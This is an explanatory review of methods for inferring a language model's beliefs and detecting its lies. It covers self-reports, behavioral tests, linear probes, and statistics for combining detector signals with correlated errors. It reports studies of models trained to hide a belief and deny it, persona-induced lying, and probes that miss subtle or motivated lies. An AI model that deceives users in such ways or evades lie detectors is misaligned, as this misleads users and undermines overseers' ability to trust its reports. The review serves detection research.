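# Estimating what a language model believes from its statements, behavior and activations

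## What counts as a model's belief, and three ways of looking for it

A language model's beliefs are what it takes to be true. Researchers try to infer them from three sources: the model's statements, its behavior, and the numbers its network computes while it processes text. These sources can disagree. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to assume that its user is female and to deny assuming this. When a user asked it to translate a few sentences about a trip to the bakery into French, the model wrote *je suis allée* and *très contente*, the forms a woman uses for herself (a man would write *allé* and *content*). But when asked directly whether it believed the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. A small classifier attached to the network might output "female" based on the model's internal state, even during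 the denial.

The denial is a self-report, the translation is behavior, and the classifier works on activations. All three are evidence about the belief, but they can mislead in different ways.

### Self-report

To collect a self-report, a researcher asks the model what it believes, how sure it is, or whether its last answer was a lie. The model answers with a sentence, a yes or no, or a probability. Asking the same question in several wordings shows whether the answer is stable. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think this questioning is often sufficient when the answers stay consistent. It fails when the model is keeping up a lie, because the model then keeps its false answers consistent too.

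A sincere report can also be ill-informed. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a model asked about its beliefs probably answers without looking up the internal state that holds the information. It only has to produce a reasonable answer of the kind its training favored. Self-reports are still useful evidence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that the probabilities models state are fairly good measurements of belief, especially in highly capable models.

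Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the gender example, this text mentions that the user is female and that the model should deny knowing it. A chain of thought counts as a report because it is text the model generates. It is sometimes more candid than the answer because it is not addressed to the user, but this is not guaranteed. Cooney and colleagues caution that their model's reasoning text may not reflect its underlying computation, because they trained it on examples that included such text.

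### Behavior

A behavioral test is a task whose outcome depends on a belief that the task doesn't ask about. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who keeps investing in the S&P 500, and so presumably believes it will rise, whether or not they ever say so. The French translation works the same way, because French grammar requires a choice that the user's English left open.

A model's actions depend on its goals and abilities as well as its beliefs. A model with poor French might write the feminine *allée* by mistake, without believing the user is a woman, and one with good French might use the masculine by default while "knowing" that she is. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two let an observer guess the third. Animals' desires are rarely in doubt (food, safety, mates), so observers can infer their beliefs from their actions.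 Nobody is sure what language models desire, or whether they desire anything, so an observer has to infer both beliefs and desires from what they do.

The same difficulty arises with bets. Smolin and Wilder discuss a model that gives an event a 60% chance but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which someone simply maximizing expected gain would accept at any probability above one third. The model may have no coherent belief about the event, or it may have one and translate it badly into choices.

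Chatbots pose a further complication because their only actions are more sentences. When a chatbot contradicts itself, nothing marks either sentence as an action rather than a mere claim. Smith and colleagues expect agents, such as models that edit code or operate tools, to give better evidence, because an agent can do something that conflicts with what it says.

### Activations and linear probes

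A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. These vectors are the model's activations. The model uses the last token's vector in the final layer to compute probabilities for the next token. It computes new activations for each text, using weights that stay the same after training.

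An activation probe is a small, separate classifier that takes one of these vectors and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. To build one, researchers feed the model many statements with known answers, such as "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Canada" (false), and save the vector at a chosen token and layer, often the statement's last token and a layer near the middle. They then train the probe to predict each label from the vector, without access to the words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares the task to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

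A linear probe does this with a weighted sum. For a vector *h* with entries h₁, h₂ and so on, it computes

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and converts s into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until true statements get high numbers and false ones low numbers. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. With weights 2 and −1 and b = −1, a statement whose vector is (1.5, 0.2) gets s = 1.8 and a probe output of 0.86, while one at (0.1, 0.9) gets s = −1.7 and an output of 0.15. Geometrically, the weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies. The 0.86 expresses the probe's confidence about the label. It is not automatically the model's own degree of confidence in the statement.

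A probe can classify statements correctly by detecting a property other than truth. It has to be trained on statements whose truth nobody disputes, and among such statements truth coincides with other properties, like being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein note that probes of a kind Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023 were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. Once the set included negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes' training had included some other negations.

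von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such stand-ins on purpose. In one of their tests the model gets a sum, 7 + 6, and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer then appears in the wrong format, as "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right format, as "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes they tried favored the wrong answer. The probes had apparently learned to register whether the model was following instructions, which in their training data mostly went together with telling the truth.

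### Two accounts of belief

How much weight to give a model's statements, behavior and activations depends partly on what a belief is. Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it, if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and acts rationally on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in 1981, in a line that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, that any system whose behavior this supposition predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, give an example of behavior that the supposition would help explain. Models sometimes use new names for new things, which would make sense if they had beliefs, desires and intentions.

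On this account, the most important evidence is the model's behavior in as many different situations as possible. Self-reports count as behavior to be explained too. In the bakery case, the hypothesis that the model believes the user is female and aims to hide it predicts both the endings and the denial, whereas the hypothesis that it has no idea predicts only the denial. A probe reading matters insofar as it improves the predictions. Smith and colleagues, who take this view, allow that an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief but do not require one. They also accept that several sets of beliefs and goals may predict the same behavior equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which set the model has.

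On the representational account, believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behavior. Herrmann and Levinstein develop this account for language models, without claiming that every theory of belief needs such states. They look inside the model for practical reasons. Its behavior is limited and its goals are obscure, but researchers can inspect and alter every number in the network. They set four standards for calling a representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

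Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should be able to answer correctly, such as the locations of cities but not the existence of free will. Coherence means that the beliefs are logically consistent and survive rewording, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" are both decoded as true or both as false. Uniformity means that one way of decoding works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence against uniformity in current models, because Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth can differ between plain and negated statements about cities. Use means that the model draws on the representation when it produces text.

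Use is the hardest criterion to check, and a probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the representation it reads. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Researchers could shift the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward the false side. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation was guiding its advice.

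The representational account treats activations as the primary evidence but needs behavior to confirm it. For the French sentences, it would require an internal state that represents "female" and evidence that flipping this state changes *allée* to *allé*. The two accounts are closer in practice than their definitions suggest. Goldstein and Levinstein (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2026) observe that nearly every theory of belief combines internal representations with dispositions to act.

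Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes get too much credit. A person can accept a claim as good enough to act on without believing it. Acceptance depends on the stakes in a way that belief roughly does not, so telling them apart requires observation in many contexts. A probe trained on true and false sentences is too coarse to make this distinction. The objection is stronger now than it would have been in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein could still write that language models do no long-term planning. Models increasingly work as agents, which gives researchers more behavior to observe.

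### Lies, errors, roles and reflexes

When the channels conflict, people often suspect the model of lying. Cooney and colleagues use a common definition, on which a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. Everyday usage typically also requires an intent to deceive. A false statement that the model believes is an error. For example, a model whose training data ended before an election may name the wrong president and believe its answer, so a lie detector should not flag it.

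Training can also produce false statements that have little to do with belief. Smith and colleagues mention a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model is probably carrying out a conditioned response, much as an opossum plays dead, rather than attempting to deceive her. To tell the difference, they suggest varying the circumstances. A dog that whines at the door in order to play in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly skeptical, that explanation becomes more likely. The equivalent test for a model is to change what the listener knows and see whether the false answers change too.

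Role-play is harder to classify. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its opening instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to persuade Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the instruction without "pretend" may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest.

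Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and they check this by sampling five answers to each question. Under this definition, a model playing a flat-earther counts as lying when it denies that the Earth is round. They chose it for safety reasons, because the user receives the same falsehood whatever caused it. The definition makes it possible to label lies, but it leaves open what, if anything, the model believes while in character.

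### Scoring a detector

A detector usually gives each statement a score, and studies summarize its performance with two measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a lie) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case (an honest statement). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that score above a chosen threshold and the share of honest statements that score below it. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

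A lie detector might give three lies scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest statements scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags two of the three lies and none of the honest statements, so its balanced accuracy is 0.83. With a threshold of 0.95, it flags nothing, and balanced accuracy drops to 0.5 while AUROC stays at 0.89.

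Real detectors show the same gap. One probe that Cooney and colleagues tested on models trained to hide a belief had an AUROC of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52. It still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary text was wrong for these models.

An AUROC well below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rank examples in the wrong order. Von Klinski and colleagues found this when they tested probes on role-play with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One probe reads the activations at the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?". It scored 0.901 when the true answers came with a plain assistant prompt and the false ones with a persona prompt, so that the prompt alone revealed whether an answer was true. When both kinds of answer came with the same persona prompt, it scored 0.328. A probe that the researchers trained on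 examples that included instructions to answer incorrectly scored 0.976 on this harder test. They expect that other confounders remain. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests they had built around suspected confounders, but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

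## How to combine signals that may share their errors

How much one reading should change an estimate depends on how often the detector fires on lies and how often it fires on honest answers. If a probe fires on 80% of lies and 10% of honest answers, it is 8 times as likely to fire when the model is lying as when it is honest, a factor called the likelihood ratio.

Bayes' rule combines likelihood ratios with a prior, the estimate before any signal has come in. It works in odds, the probability that the answer is a lie divided by the probability that it is not, so a prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, gives the rule for a series of medical tests:

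posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The multiplication is correct only if the signals are conditionally independent. Among lies, knowing whether one signal fired must not help predict whether another did, and the same must hold among honest answers. Two good lie detectors can meet this condition and still tend to agree across a mixed set of answers, because both respond to the lies.

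### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher initially estimates a 10% chance that a model's answer is a lie. A probe and a behavioral test then both flag the answer as a lie, and the model denies lying when asked.

| Signal | Rate among lies | Rate among honest answers | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after this signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | – | – | 10% |
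| Probe fires | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% |
| Behavioral test fires | 60% | 10% | 6 | 84% |
| Model denies lying | 90% | 99% | 0.91 | 83% |

The final odds are 1/9 × 8 × 6 × 0.91, or about 4.8 to 1, which is a probability of 83%.

The denial hardly changes the estimate because lying and honest models both deny lying nearly every time. An admission would be much stronger evidence. On these numbers, 10% of lying models and 1% of honest ones say they lied, so an admission has a likelihood ratio of 10 and would by itself raise the estimate from 10% to 53%.

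If the behavioral test only repeats the probe's information, the researcher should leave out the factor of 6, and the estimate drops to about 45%. The researcher cannot detect this repetition from the test's own error rates. A test that depends only on the probe's output, firing 74% of the time when the probe has fired and 3% when it has not, would add no information to the probe. It would also fire on 60% of lies and 10% of honest answers.

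Most pairs of signals probably fall between full independence and pure repetition. With enough labeled cases, researchers can measure the behavioral test's likelihood ratio using only the cases in which the probe fired, and multiply by that instead of 6. This gives the right answer however the two signals depend on each other. Researchers can also use labeled cases to test for conditional independence directly, as *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows for repeated medical tests.

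### Where shared errors come from

Two signals share errors when something other than the belief affects both. Medical tests share errors if they measure the same biomarker or all tend to miss mild cases, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. Lie detectors may similarly all catch blatant lies and miss subtle ones.

A model's answers and its activations both come from weights trained on the same text. If that text repeats a false sentence often enough, the model may call the sentence true and a probe may also classify it as true. Both signals are then wrong about the facts, but they may be right about what the model believes, since it may have absorbed the misconception. Both could also be responding to the sentence's familiarity. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026)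 leaves both explanations open for the false claims that its models jointly accepted.

A probe trained on labels taken from the model's answers learns to predict what the model will say, so its agreement with the self-report adds no independent evidence. Factual labels do not always prevent this. If the model tells the truth in every training example, the correct answer always matches the model's output, and the probe could learn either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a game in which probes were fitted on exchanges with an ally. In deceptive exchanges, probes on the middle layers still read the true answer, but those on later layers gave the opposite answer. A researcher using a late-layer probe would have treated the lie and the probe's matching output as two separate pieces of evidence.

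Many lie probes learn from prompted lies, which researchers obtain by instructing a model to deceive. The label then records that the instruction was deceptive, which is not quite the same as the model having lied. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, *The Truth Was Never Gone* calculates that the two labels agree at the rate

½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is how often the model lies under that instruction. If it lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 85% under the deceptive one, the labels agree 90% of the time. At 100%, the training data cannot distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector. A behavioral test tuned on the same prompts could have the same flaw, and both might then fire on an honest answer to a suspicious-looking prompt.

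A judge with the same knowledge as the model also has the same gaps, so it may rate a false statement as honest because it believes the statement too. Using a more capable judge may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

### How much the overlap costs

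The closest measurements come from different models judging the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a panel of ten judges from five small open models with two prompts each, and asked them which of two responses was better. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

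n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Ten judges at 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three far more accurate judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an average correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4. (The formula describes how much averaging reduces noise. It does not predict how often the majority is right, which for these three was 93% of the time.)

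Choosing judges from different companies did little to help, because frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that the three most correlated pairs of judges each came from two different model families, with Claude and Gemini the most correlated pair.

Models can still share errors when their activations are read instead of their text. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, comparing each model's yes-or-no output with a probe on its activations. After they adjusted the outputs so that both methods labeled claims true equally often, the share of false claims accepted by both models in a pair was 13.3% for outputs and 9.1% for probes. The rate was lower for probes because each probe made fewer mistakes. The probes' errors were no less correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for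 the outputs.

The same study separates the two effects with a formula for how often two signals err together:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is how often both signals would err together if their errors were independent, with rates p₁ and p₂, and the second is the extra overlap. In the worked example, each signal fires on 10% of honest answers. If these false alarms were independent, both signals would fire on 1% of honest answers, but a correlation of 0.28 raises this to 3.5%. The fused estimate then falls from 83% to 58%, even if the signals stay independent among lies. The 0.28 is a stand-in that comes from probes on different models, so a probe and a behavioral test on one model could overlap more or less.

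### Weights for correlated numerical signals

Some signals are numbers rather than alarms. A researcher might have two estimates of the probability that a model gives to rain, one from its stated forecast and one from its bets. If neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, the weighted average with the smallest error uses the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. This matrix holds the variance of each signal's error and the covariance of each pair. With **1** for a column of ones, the weights are

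w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, study these weights for economic forecasts. For two signals whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the first gets the weight

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the second gets the rest. Take standard deviations of 1 and 2. If the errors are uncorrelated, the weights are 4/5 and 1/5. If the correlation is 0.5, the first weight is (4 − 1) / (1 + 4 − 2) = 1, and the noisier signal gets nothing.

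The zero arises because these are exactly the numbers we would get if the noisier signal were a copy of the better one with unrelated noise added. Such a copy contains no new information about the belief.

At higher correlations, the noisier signal's weight becomes negative. With a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 4/3 and −1/3, so if the better signal reads 60% and the noisier one 75%, the combined estimate is 55%, below both. The two signals probably err in the same direction, and the noisier one by more, so when the noisier one is higher, both are probably too high.

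This correction is risky when the correlation is a guess. If the true correlation is 0.5, the weights 4/3 and −1/3 produce an error variance of 1.33, compared with 1.00 for the better signal alone. Radchenko and colleagues find that the weights are most unstable when two signals are highly correlated and about equally noisy. Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero, which makes the combined estimate more stable. In the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, though, other cut-offs often did better than zero.

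### Four kinds of combiner

The simplest way to combine two probabilities is to average them, which researchers have done with a probe and a model's own answer. Each input should first be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it scores at 70% are lies. But Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. The average is underconfident because it cannot be more confident than its most confident input. In the worked example, the probe alone would give 47% and the behavioral test alone 40%. Their average is 44%, but if they are independent, the correct figure is 84%. The average therefore needs to be calibrated again on labeled cases.

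Averaging has an advantage when signals overlap. If the behavioral test only repeats the probe's information, the correct figure is 47%, and the average is just a few points off. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that averaging can also help when the inputs are overconfident.

Adding log-odds is Bayes' rule again, with a sum in place of the product:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + …

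Multiplying odds makes full use of independent signals but double-counts the evidence that dependent signals share. It also needs better-calibrated inputs than averaging does, because an error in any input's odds changes the final odds by the same factor. If the prior is even and a probe outputs 0.99 where 0.90 would be right, the final odds are 11 times too high. The prior must also be counted only once. The 47% and 40% above both already include the 10% prior, and multiplying their odds without dividing out one copy of the prior odds gives 37%, which is lower than either.

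A trained combiner learns the weights from labeled examples. Logistic regression, the usual choice, computes a weighted sum of the signals' scores, just as a linear probe does with activations. If two signals carry the same information, it can divide the weight between them instead of counting them twice. The scores don't need to be calibrated first, and the output is roughly calibrated for cases like the training examples. If half the training examples were lies but only 10% of answers in actual use are, the researcher has to subtract log 9 from the sum. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that regression in its usual form also requires every signal for every case.

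Learned weights often work less well than expected when labels are scarce. Economists have so often found that a plain average of forecasts beats sophisticated weights that they call this the "forecast combination puzzle". *Forecast combinations* attributes much of the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights. For small samples, it recommends equal weights or weights that ignore correlations between the forecasts' errors. This advice probably applies to lie detection, because labeled lies are usually scarce.

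A rule can also use a signal only in some contexts, for instance by ignoring denials whenever the model has something to hide. This requires separate error rates for each context and a reliable way to recognize which context applies. Hossain and colleagues tested the idea on judges. Discounting agreement among judges with correlated errors helped when most judges failed on the same items, and looking for support outside a small group helped when only that group shared a weakness. In the second case, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions got worse. None of the fixed rules they tried was best in both cases, so they trained a selector to pick one using a small set of trusted examples. On eight further datasets about factual accuracy, with 100 labeled examples each, the selector always chose a plain majority vote.

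### Estimating error rates without known answers

All of this assumes that researchers know how often each signal is wrong, but for real lies they often lack the labels needed to measure this. Medical statisticians faced the same problem with diseases that no test detects perfectly. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated observers' error rates when a patient's true response was unavailable. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority view. It calculates each observer's error rates as if the guess were right, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The truth is treated as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly. A model's belief can be treated the same way, with the model's answers and decisions as noisy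 observations of it.

Counting shows when this can work. Three yes-or-no signals can produce eight patterns, from all three firing to none. The frequencies of the eight patterns add up to 1, so seven of them are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the share of lies π, each signal's rate of firing on lies (h₁, h₂, h₃), and each signal's rate of firing on honest answers (f₁, f₂, f₃). If the signals are conditionally independent, each pattern supplies an equation, such as

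P(all three fire) = π h₁h₂h₃ + (1 − π) f₁f₂f₃

and seven equations are enough to find seven unknowns. With two signals there are three equations and five unknowns, which is too few.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests by giving both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. If each test's error rates are the same in both populations, there are six equations and six unknowns. They applied this method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium, where they estimated that 3% and 72% of people were infected. They calculated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study of 362 patients whose infection was confirmed by culture had found 3.0% and 3.3%.

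Swapping "sick" and "healthy" throughout gives a solution that fits the data equally well, so researchers have to know from other evidence that at least one test is better than chance. For lie detection, they have to know that at least one signal fires more often on lies than on honest statements.

Dependence breaks the method because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose a researcher applies it to the probe from the worked example, an exact copy of that probe, and the behavioral test, this time independent of both. The probe and its copy always agree, so the only solution, apart from its mirror image, is that both are perfect. The estimated share of lies is then 17%, which is how often the probe fires, instead of 10%. The behavioral test, the only independent signal, looks the worst of the three. It appears to catch 34% of lies instead of 60%, because the method scores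 it against the probe's output, including the probe's mistakes.

With three signals, the equations fit perfectly even when the signals share errors, so the fit cannot test the assumption of independence. Researchers therefore have to argue for it. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* argues that its tests are independent because they have different targets, although two of the three look for antibodies. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that a fourth signal gives six more equations than unknowns, which makes a check possible, but warns that passing the check does not prove independence.

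Wrongly assuming independence can cause large errors. In simulations with two highly dependent tests, *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* found that this assumption threw off estimates of the tests' accuracy by up to 20%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that Dawid and Skene's method was less accurate than a simple majority vote on one of its language datasets.

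Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two signals both accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. On three of the datasets, this exposed only 5% to 39% of the errors that pairs of probes shared. In many of the other cases, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which can't be distinguished from both being right without labels.

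### When the model has a motive to deceive

Hui and Walter's method with two populations requires each test's error rates to be the same in both. That is plausible for a skin test used in a school and a sanatorium. For a language model, the natural second population would be a set of prompts that give it a reason to lie. But that reason could also make the model deny lying more often, avoid behavior that would reveal the lie, or tell subtler lies. The prompts would then change the error rates along with the share of lies, and the method could not separate the two changes.

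Probes can have the same problem without any deliberate evasion. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The probes separated truthful responses almost perfectly from lies the models were instructed to tell, but they flagged only 9% of uninstructed lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the probes are broken, because the missed lies were subtle. Many misled by omission or euphemism, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful version.

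The false alarm rate can also change. A probe trained on one collection of lies and applied to another flagged about half of the smaller model's honest responses at a threshold that caught 99% of lies. A flag at that threshold therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

If the probe in the worked example flagged 9% of lies and still flagged 10% of honest answers, its likelihood ratio would be 0.9 instead of 8. A researcher who kept using 8 would report an 83% chance of a lie, when the three signals together supported only 35%.

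## Averaging a probe with the model's own answer

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, averaged a probe's output with the model's own answer to ordinary factual questions, using two small open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Such questions are a simpler place to start combining signals because they give a model no obvious motive to deceive. Earlier studies had found probes slightly more accurate than models' answers, and some researchers had concluded that the models were lying. Liu and colleagues wanted to know why probes and answers disagree.

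### Reading the answer and the probe

The researchers gave each model a question and compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, without having it write one out. In their example, "Is Sting a police officer?", the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20. Rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.78.

They trained a linear probe on question-and-answer pairs labeled correct or incorrect. To score a candidate answer, they added it to the question and gave the probe the last vector from the model's final layer. The probe then estimated the chance that the answer was correct, which was 0.1 for "yes" in the Sting example.

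The mixture is a weighted average of the two:

p(answer) = λ × p_probe(answer) + (1 − λ) × p_model(answer)

The probe's weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues chose it using 500 validation examples from each dataset, then measured accuracy on separate test questions. With λ at 0.5, the mixture gives "yes" in the Sting example a probability of (0.1 + 0.78) / 2 = 0.44, so it correctly answers "no". With two possible answers and equal weights, the mixture always gives the same answer as the signal further from 50%.

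### Where the mixture helped

The three datasets were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions based on search queries), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false factual claims written by crowdworkers). For SciQ, the researchers kept the correct answer and one wrong one, so every question was a choice between two options. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Dataset | Answer | Probe | Mixture |
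|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| GPT-2 XL | SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| GPT-J | BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT-J | SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| GPT-J | CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The mixture beat the probe in four of the six cases. The largest gain was 1.9 points, for GPT-J on SciQ, where the mixture made about one-sixth fewer errors than the probe. Liu and colleagues describe the SciQ gains as nearly as large as the probe's advantage over the model's answers, but this overstates the GPT-J result, since the probe's advantage there was 4.5 points. The gains of 0.2 and 0.3 points on the other datasets are small enough to be chance.

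On CREAK, GPT-J's answers were about as accurate as guessing, so they could add almost nothing to the probe. The result on BoolQ is harder to explain, because the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, which should favor averaging. The reason is probably poor calibration. When the two signals disagree, a mixture generally follows the more confident one, so it works only if that signal is usually right. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, but its answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ.

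### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu and colleagues sorted the test questions by how much probability each signal assigned to the correct answer. They counted a signal as confidently right if that probability was above two thirds and confidently wrong if it was below one third.

| | Answer confidently wrong | Answer unsure | Answer confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
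| **Probe unsure** | Model confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

In model confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe is unsure. Averaging does badly here because the more confident signal is wrong. If the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to a false answer and the probe assigns it 0.45, the mixture rejects the answer only when the probe's weight λ is above 0.89. Calibrating the model's answers before averaging would pull unjustified 90% probabilities toward 50%.

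Heterogeneity means the probe and the model's own answer are accurate on different questions. Averaging works well in this case because the more confident signal is also the correct one. If researchers could tell in advance which questions suit the probe, they could improve accuracy further by varying λ from question to question.

When the probe and the model's answer are both confident but contradict each other, a compromise between them makes no sense. All the weight should go to the probe if the model is hiding what it knows, and to the answer if the probe is wrong. An equal average of 0.95 and 0.05 is 0.50, which looks like ignorance even though the evidence conflicts. Reporting the two numbers separately is more informative.

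Researchers need to know the correct answer to tell "deception" from probe error, or confabulation from heterogeneity, so they can't use these categories to choose the weight for a new question. Labeled examples can show how common each kind of disagreement is in a dataset, and a single λ reflects that overall balance.

On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the model's answer were rarely both confident when they disagreed. If hidden knowledge had caused most of the disagreements on these datasets, the probe should have been right much more often than the answer in those cases, but it was not. CREAK had a significant number of cases in the "deception" cell, but also many probe errors. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per experiment and suspect that a better one would change the CREAK results substantially. They put "deception" in quotation marks because they do not claim that the models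 intended to mislead anyone.

### What the probe learned from its labels

The comparison between probe and answer was uneven because the probe was trained on examples from each dataset, while the model was given none before answering. To test the effect of this difference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-and-answer pairs. Its answers then scored 6.9 points higher than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 points higher on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on BoolQ. Much of the probe's original advantage may therefore have come from training on the task.

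Later evidence on GPT-2 XL is consistent with this. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested whether activation probes could detect false answers better than the probabilities of the words the model generated. The probabilities did better for six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters. For GPT-2 XL, the AUROC was 0.730 for the probabilities and 0.705 for the probe. These probes read positions at the start of the answer, whereas those in the 2023 study read a vector that came after a complete answer, which may explain some of the difference.

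Because λ was chosen to give the most correct answers according to the labels, the mixture estimates what is true rather than what the model believes. If the model has absorbed a popular misconception, a mixture that gives the correct answer will estimate the model's belief incorrectly.

### Whether the answer depends on what the probe reads

Aniket Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether a truth probe reads the same belief that the model's answer expresses. When he asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, they called 41% to 89% of that era's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings also moved toward "true". These shifts suggest, but don't establish, that the persona changed the models' beliefs and that those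 beliefs changed their answers.

Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations. In the standard way of doing this, researchers take a direction **u** of length 1 and replace each vector **h** with

**h** − (**h** · **u**) **u**

All statements then have the same position along **u**, so later layers cannot use that position to tell true from false. If the answers had depended on these directions, the models should have gone back to rejecting the old falsehoods. But the persona's effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona had raised acceptance from 5% to 60%, shrinking its effect by 13% would still leave acceptance at about 53%.

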